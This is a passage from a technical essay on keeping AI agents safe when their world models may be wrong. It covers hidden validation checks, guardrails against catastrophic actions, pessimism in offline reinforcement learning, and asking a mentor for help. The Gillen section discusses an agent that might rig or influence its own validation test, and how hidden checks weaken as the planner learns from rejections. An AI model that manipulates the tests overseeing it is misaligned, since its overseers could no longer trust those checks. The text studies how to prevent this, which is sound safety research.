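To find out which case applies, the agent works out what plan it would make if it pursued *g* alone and expected to carry the plan out immediately, then tests that plan against the validation goal. This assumes that the agent can run the inner search without using its knowledge of the test. Gillen calls the assumption "load bearing" but considers it reasonable, because game-playing programs routinely simulate opponents with less information than the programs have. As a precaution, the designers can make shutting down worth more than succeeding, so that if the agent does rig the test, it does so in favour of stopping.

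Commenters raised two main objections. One was that a loophole and a clever, unexpected solution have no structural difference, so blocking one blocks the other. Gillen replied that they differ in whether people want them, and that the checks have no downside if they include only things people want. Gillen and the commenter largely agreed in the end. For example, it is reasonable to check that the house stays quiet, but requiring the plan to use the kettle could rule out a better way to make coffee.

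The other objection concerned the scheme's need for an agent that doesn't try to influence whether its plan passes, even though an accurate agent knows it could. A commenter argued that if an agent with complete and consistent preferences prefers one plan to another, it can't value both the same as shutting down, so it will have a reason to help or hinder at least one of them. Gillen answered that the agent needs the true result to know which goal to pursue, so like a patient taking a medical test, it has no wish to falsify the result. The commenter doubted the comparison because a patient already wants what the test serves, and the discussion didn't settle the point.

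Gillen's scheme is designed to catch badly stated goals, not wrong predictions, which leaves a more immediate gap for this safeguard. The same world model predicts whether the plan meets the target and whether it passes validation. If that model is A, it predicts that a run at 2.5 m/s will stop in time, make no noise and leave the wall intact, so the plan passes every check.

Designers could adapt this method by hiding rival models from the planner as well as goals. The planner would search using A, and B would judge only the finished plan. The planner would still learn something about the hidden rivals from each rejection, so they would become less effective with repeated use. A rival with the same blind spot as A would also approve the same bad plans. Afrin and Shihab recommend outside checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test alongside a separate judge. For the cart, directly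 measuring how well the wheels grip the floor would be a better hidden check than a sixth network trained on the same three records.

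## What caution costs, and what an agent can do besides stopping

Measuring how well the cart's wheels grip takes time, and other precautions have drawbacks too. An agent that considers rival models gives up reward whenever it rejects a plan that would have worked. It interrupts people when it asks for help, and it needs extra computing to train the rivals and search through them. Operators will probably switch off a safeguard that is too burdensome, so these drawbacks also affect safety.

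### A game with exploding actions

Bengio and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses under their guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 steps per episode. Researchers call this kind of game a bandit, after the slot machine, because the player has to try the actions to find out which gives the highest reward. The agent can see each action's ten features, which are randomly on or off. An action's average reward is the number of its "on" features that appear on a hidden list, and single rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists and updates the weights after every reward.

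If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at the average reward expected from the best action, so the most attractive actions are also the most dangerous. They compare this to a company whose profits conflict with safety.

Before each step, a guardrail forbids every action whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit *C*. If it forbids all ten actions, the episode ends. The next table compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

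| Estimate that the guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The true probability, which a real guardrail couldn't know | Almost no deaths when *C* is low, many when *C* is 0.1 |
| The average over all lists, by weight | No deaths when *C* is low, many when it is higher, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
| The highest probability under any list in the set that α defines | Anything from many deaths to almost no activity, depending on α |
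| The probability under the list with the largest product of weight and predicted harm | About as restrictive as the α rule with a low α |

Even the guardrail that uses the true world model fails when *C* is 0.1, because the limit applies to each step separately. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk below 5% for the whole episode, *C* would have to be about 0.002.

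A lower α lets more theories into the set. When α is near 0, the guardrail rejects almost every action, so the agent seldom dies but earns little reward. When α is near 1, the set contains little besides the leading theory, so the guardrail rarely rejects an action and the agent often dies. Raising α increases the reward up to a point, but when *C* is 0.1 and α is high, early deaths start to reduce it.

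A rough calculation shows why a small α is so restrictive. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. For an action with five features on, the chance of an explosion on the first step is 15% averaged over all 1,024 lists, but 82% under the lists in which all five features pay. If α is below about 0.001, every list is in the set at the start, so the guardrail uses 82%. With *C* at 0.1, it allows only actions with at most two features on. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten actions qualifies, and the game ends before the agent acts.

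More data would shrink the set, but only slowly. When two lists differ by 1 in the reward they predict for an action, taking that action once shifts the odds toward the right list by a factor of about 1.6 on average. Reducing the wrong list's weight to a thousandth of the right one's takes about 14 such steps, which is more than half the episode.

The theorem behind the rule also needs a small α. In this game, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − 1,024α that the guardrail won't underestimate the harm, so an α above 0.001 guarantees nothing. Bengio and colleagues found that guardrails with larger values of α overestimated the harm much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

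With α in the middle of its range, the cautious guardrail performed much like averaging, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. A likely reason is that the set is then small, holding ten of the 1,024 lists at the start when α is 0.1. Taking the highest of ten estimates is cautious, but the average also includes alarming lists outside the set, so either figure can be larger.

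The game is also unusually favorable to averaging, because the agent's starting weights are exactly right. The computer draws the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists that the agent weights equally. The argument for heeding the worst plausible theory was that nobody can trust a weight such as B's 0.001. To test that argument, researchers would have to give the agent the wrong starting weights, for example by drawing the hidden list mostly from those the agent considers unlikely.

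### The case against pessimism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether an agent that learns from fixed records needs pessimism. Their simplest example is a two-armed bandit. The records cover only one arm, which gives a reward half the time. An ensemble trained on those records is about ten times as uncertain about the other arm, so an agent with a large penalty for disagreement within the ensemble never tries it. Their own agent has no such penalty, but it remembers what has happened since it started acting. It tries the new arm briefly, then settles on whichever arm is better.

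Suppose the agent has 100 pulls and uses the first ten on the new arm. If that arm pays 10% of the time, the agent loses about four of the 50 payouts it could have expected from the familiar arm. If the new arm pays 90% of the time, the agent gains about 40. A pessimistic agent therefore gives up the most when its records come from poor behaviour, because those records probably leave out the best actions.

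Their method for larger problems, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 networks. For each imagined run, it picks one network at random and uses that network throughout. The policy learns to do well on average across these runs, and its memory lets it adapt to whichever network is generating the run. NEUBAY uses disagreement only to end an imagined run, once the networks differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

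Removing the penalty makes agents overrate actions that are missing from the data. NEUBAY counters this with very long imagined runs. After *H* imagined steps, the estimated value of an action is

value = Σ<sub>*j* < *H*</sub> γ<sup>*j*</sup> *r*<sub>*j*</sub> + γ<sup>*H*</sup> *Q*

where *r*<sub>*j*</sub> are the rewards that the world model predicts and *Q* is the agent's own guess about everything afterwards. The guess is the part most prone to over-optimism. If γ is 0.99, it has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. Many of NEUBAY's runs lasted between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues ended the runs at a much lower level of disagreement, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

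They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that uses a world model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is behind on every average, but each row compares it with the strongest of many competitors. It set the best score so far on seven datasets, though only three of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets recorded from poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with better behaviour and fairly broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 with decent behaviour but narrow coverage.

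Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a more direct comparison, because nothing else changes. On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, a small penalty made no difference to the average score, and the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one dataset from a one-legged hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. A penalty doesn't always help when coverage is narrow. On the four mazes where NEUBAY scored at all, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

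These are good reasons not to penalise uncertainty by default, but there is a practical difficulty. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real task. This is normal for such benchmarks, but an operator who fears a crash can't do it.

The computing requirements were modest. On one running task, training all 100 networks took six hours and training the agent took 4.4 hours, with three such training runs sharing one graphics processor. Adding networks had little effect on the running time. A hundred versions of a large video model would need far more computation.

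### Why an average can hide a rare disaster

A simulated robot that falls over gets up in the next episode, so benchmarks count a fall as lost points. Suppose the cart scores 2.5 points on a fast run and 1.5 on a slow one, and each fast run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. If someone repairs the cart after every crash and each crash loses only a few points, fast runs are better. If the first crash destroys the cart, fast runs will score about 2,500 points in total, on average. A cart that always runs slowly passes that total after about 1,670 runs and continues to score.

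Benchmarks are also too small to reveal such a risk. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, Ni and colleagues tested six trained agents per dataset for 20 episodes each. A failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes would have only an 11% chance of appearing in those 120 episodes. Two policies could therefore have the same score even if one is far more likely to cause a disaster.

Trying the unfamiliar arm makes sense when the worst result is a few lost payouts, but not when a single pull can end the game, because the agent then has no chance to use what it remembers. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings where the agent can adapt while it acts, and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical. The disagreement is therefore partly about which setting an agent is in, which the agent's own model may also get wrong.

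### Asking only when the surviving models disagree

Stopping is not the only response to disagreement. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, worked out when a learner can promise to ask only a limited number of questions and never give a wrong answer. Their framework, usually shortened to KWIK, is a game:

1. The learner knows a set *H* of hypotheses. An opponent secretly picks one of them as the truth.
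2. In each round the opponent chooses any input it likes.
3. The learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know".
4. If a prediction is off by more than a tolerance ε, the learner loses the whole game. The probability of losing must stay below a chosen δ.
5. If the learner says "I don't know", it sees the output, possibly with noise.

The learner must also keep its total number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed limit. The guarantee holds even when the learner's own actions affect which inputs it receives next, as a planner's do, because the opponent can choose any input.

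For a finite set of hypotheses *H* without noise, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and predicts only when they all agree. When they disagree, it asks, and the answer eliminates at least one of them, so it asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, but only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The owner therefore says "I don't know" at most 379 times before predicting every evening correctly.

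Linear rules are learnable even though there are infinitely many of them. If the output is a weighted sum of *d* known features, the learner can work out the answer for any input that is a linear combination of inputs whose answers it has already seen. It needs to ask only when an input isn't such a combination, which can happen at most *d* times. If the answers are noisy, the learner has to average over repeated observations, and the limit grows roughly as *d*³/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed error. Estimating a single probability to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 738 questions.

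Noise also means that models rarely agree exactly, so the learner needs a tolerance. Suppose two models predict the probability of a crash, and at least one is within ε/4 of the truth. If they differ by at most ε, the learner answers with their average, which is at most ε/2 from the better model and so at most 3ε/4 from the truth. If they differ by more than ε, the learner asks, and it drops a model only after its errors have built up over several such rounds.

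For other sets of hypotheses, demanding certainty can require an enormous number of examples. Suppose a run is safe only if some unknown subset of 20 yes-or-no conditions holds. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "unsafe" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most 21 times. A KWIK learner can't guess, so it has to keep seeing examples until it is sure. In the worst case, only one combination of conditions is safe, and *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that the learner may then need 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 examples for *n* conditions, or more than a million for 20.

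This happens because KWIK treats an error as infinitely bad. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as roughly a special case of a wider problem, in which an error carries an infinite penalty and abstaining a finite one. If both penalties are finite, the agent can weigh them against each other. For example, if the penalty is 10,000 for a crash and 1 for a question, the agent should ask whenever it puts the chance of a crash above 1 in 10,000. B's weight of 0.001 is high enough to justify asking, but C's weight is not.

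The guarantee also fails when *H* doesn't contain the true model, for example if the cart's wheels slip and no hypothesis includes slipping. The agent might notice that no hypothesis fits, but only after a run has contradicted them all.

Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the learner's best hypothesis to be slightly wrong, and finds that learning can then become much slower even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues point out that for linear rules, the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of features. MIRI's talk on the research agenda suggests a weaker requirement, that the learner's prior give every hypothesis at least 1/*k* of the weight that a better, unknown prior would. Initial results suggested that a learner could then do well and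 avoid catastrophes in some cases, though its prior would still have to give slipping some weight.

### Asking when a mistake can't be undone

More recent work drops the requirement of certainty and examines how close an agent can come to a mentor's safety. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance of surviving all *T* steps. This is much stricter than an average, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

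They first showed that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The agent can do better if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless. Its total extra risk compared with the mentor then approaches zero as *T* grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

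The agent doesn't maintain a set of world models. It relies on an assumption called local generalization, which limits the harm from copying what the mentor did in a similar situation:

| μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′)) | ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and *L* is some constant. The agent asks the mentor when no situation it has seen is close enough to the current one. This avoids having to list the right hypotheses, but it requires describing situations so that those with similar descriptions really are similar. If the description leaves out oil, for example, the agent can't distinguish an oily floor from a clean one.

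Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to reward. They illustrate the difficulty with an agent facing two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can't work out which is which by reasoning, so it needs help. They proved that an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor and gradually stop asking for help, even with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets.

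The guarantee is weaker when situations are complicated, because the bound on the average loss per step shrinks more slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound after *T* steps shrinks like *T*<sup>−1/(2*n* + 2)</sup>. Leaving constants aside, a million steps reduce it to 3% of its starting value when *n* is 1, but only to 53% when *n* is 10. A camera image has thousands of numbers, so the agent would first need a far shorter description of what it sees.

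Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to Bayesian world models and simplify Cohen and Hutter's mentor rule. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. Suppose *L* is 100 and the agent can count on 0.9 from its usual behaviour. A scheme that might earn 1 isn't worth trying if the agent gives it more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to −100 instead. The agent averages over its models rather than looking for the worst one, so its caution comes entirely from the size of the possible loss.

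The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. It also hands over at random, with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup> at step *t*, to learn from what the mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> of the first *T* steps, whereas Cohen and Hutter's result gave no rate. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that, when the agent follows its own plans, it never triggers a simple kind of event that no mentor has triggered before.

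The mentor's workload shrinks towards zero, but slowly. After *t* steps, each random handover lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps. If γ is 0.99, a handover after a million steps lasts 230 steps and the next starts about 100 steps after it ends, so the mentor is in charge about 70% of the time. This falls to about a quarter of the time after a billion steps. These settings suit the proof, and a practical version would probably use others. A person could not act as mentor this often, though a trusted AI policy could.

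All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the cart's operator doesn't know about the oil, an agent that has learned to match the operator will crash as well.

### Running a test that separates the rivals

When nobody knows the answer, the agent can look for an experiment. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) that investigators should develop several explanations at once, because a person with a single theory grows fond of it and starts to see support for it everywhere. Having several explanations also changes which observations are worth making, because a result that all of them predict doesn't help in choosing between them, however often someone repeats the observation.

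Taylor and colleagues describe learners that choose a picture whose label will rule out some of their remaining hypotheses. In some cases, a learner that can request a counterexample to a hypothesis learns exponentially faster. An agent with rival world models would choose an action for which the models predict different results, as Murphy's agent does in its chemistry experiments.

The cart's three models make these predictions:

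| Test speed | A | B | C | Floor needed if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 1.125 m | 1.125 m | 1.125 m |
| 2.1 m/s | 2.205 m | 6.615 m | 2.205 m | 6.615 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 3.125 m | 9.375 m | Crash | 9.375 m |

The predictions of A and B at 2.1 m/s differ by more than 4 m, far more than any likely measurement error, so one run at that speed would be enough to decide between them, even though A starts out 1,000 times as probable as B. It wouldn't distinguish A from C, because their predictions differ only at 2.5 m/s.

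The last column shows that rival model B predicts a crash during the test too, at 2.1 m/s with 5 m of free floor. If slipping triples the stopping distance, the fastest run that is safe under either model is about 1.8 m/s, which is too slow to make the wheels slip in model B. The operators therefore have to find a longer floor or pad the wall before the test can be both safe and informative.

Statisticians have a theory for choosing such tests. Atkinson and Fedorov, in *The Design of Experiments for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models* (1975), assume that one model is true and choose the experiment on which the other fits worst, even after someone has adjusted its constants to fit as well as they can. For a single test speed *v*, the aim is to find

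max<sub>*v*</sub> min<sub>θ</sub> ( *f*<sub>A</sub>(*v*) − *f*<sub>B</sub>(*v*, θ) )²

where *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the predicted distances and θ stands for B's constants. The adjustment matters. If θ includes the speed at which the wheels start to slip, a safe stop at 2.1 m/s eliminates the B in the table but not a version in which slipping starts at 2.3 m/s. That version also predicts a crash on the planned run. Only a test at 2.5 m/s or faster would rule out every version that threatens the plan, and it needs more than 9 m of floor.

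A test at exactly 2.5 m/s would also refute C, but someone could always write another contrived rival. The agent therefore still needs a simplicity penalty to decide which rivals to test.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the loss it causes and what it makes possible. Suppose again that each fast run gains 1 over a slow one, a crash loses 10,000, and B has a probability of 0.001. Driving fast without a test has an expected loss of 10, so a conclusive test is better than taking the risk if it causes a loss of less than 10. Testing is also better than staying slow if the planned fast runs would gain more than the test loses. If the test causes a loss of 5, the agent should drive slowly if it has three runs to make, and test first if it has a hundred.

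Some plans cannot be tested safely beforehand, because the danger appears only at full scale or because the agent gets only one attempt. A partial test can still help if the rival models make different predictions about some smaller effect, such as how quickly the cart slows in the first half second of braking. If no such effect exists, the agent can only choose a plan that the serious rival models also predict will be safe, or leave the decision to someone who accepts the risk.
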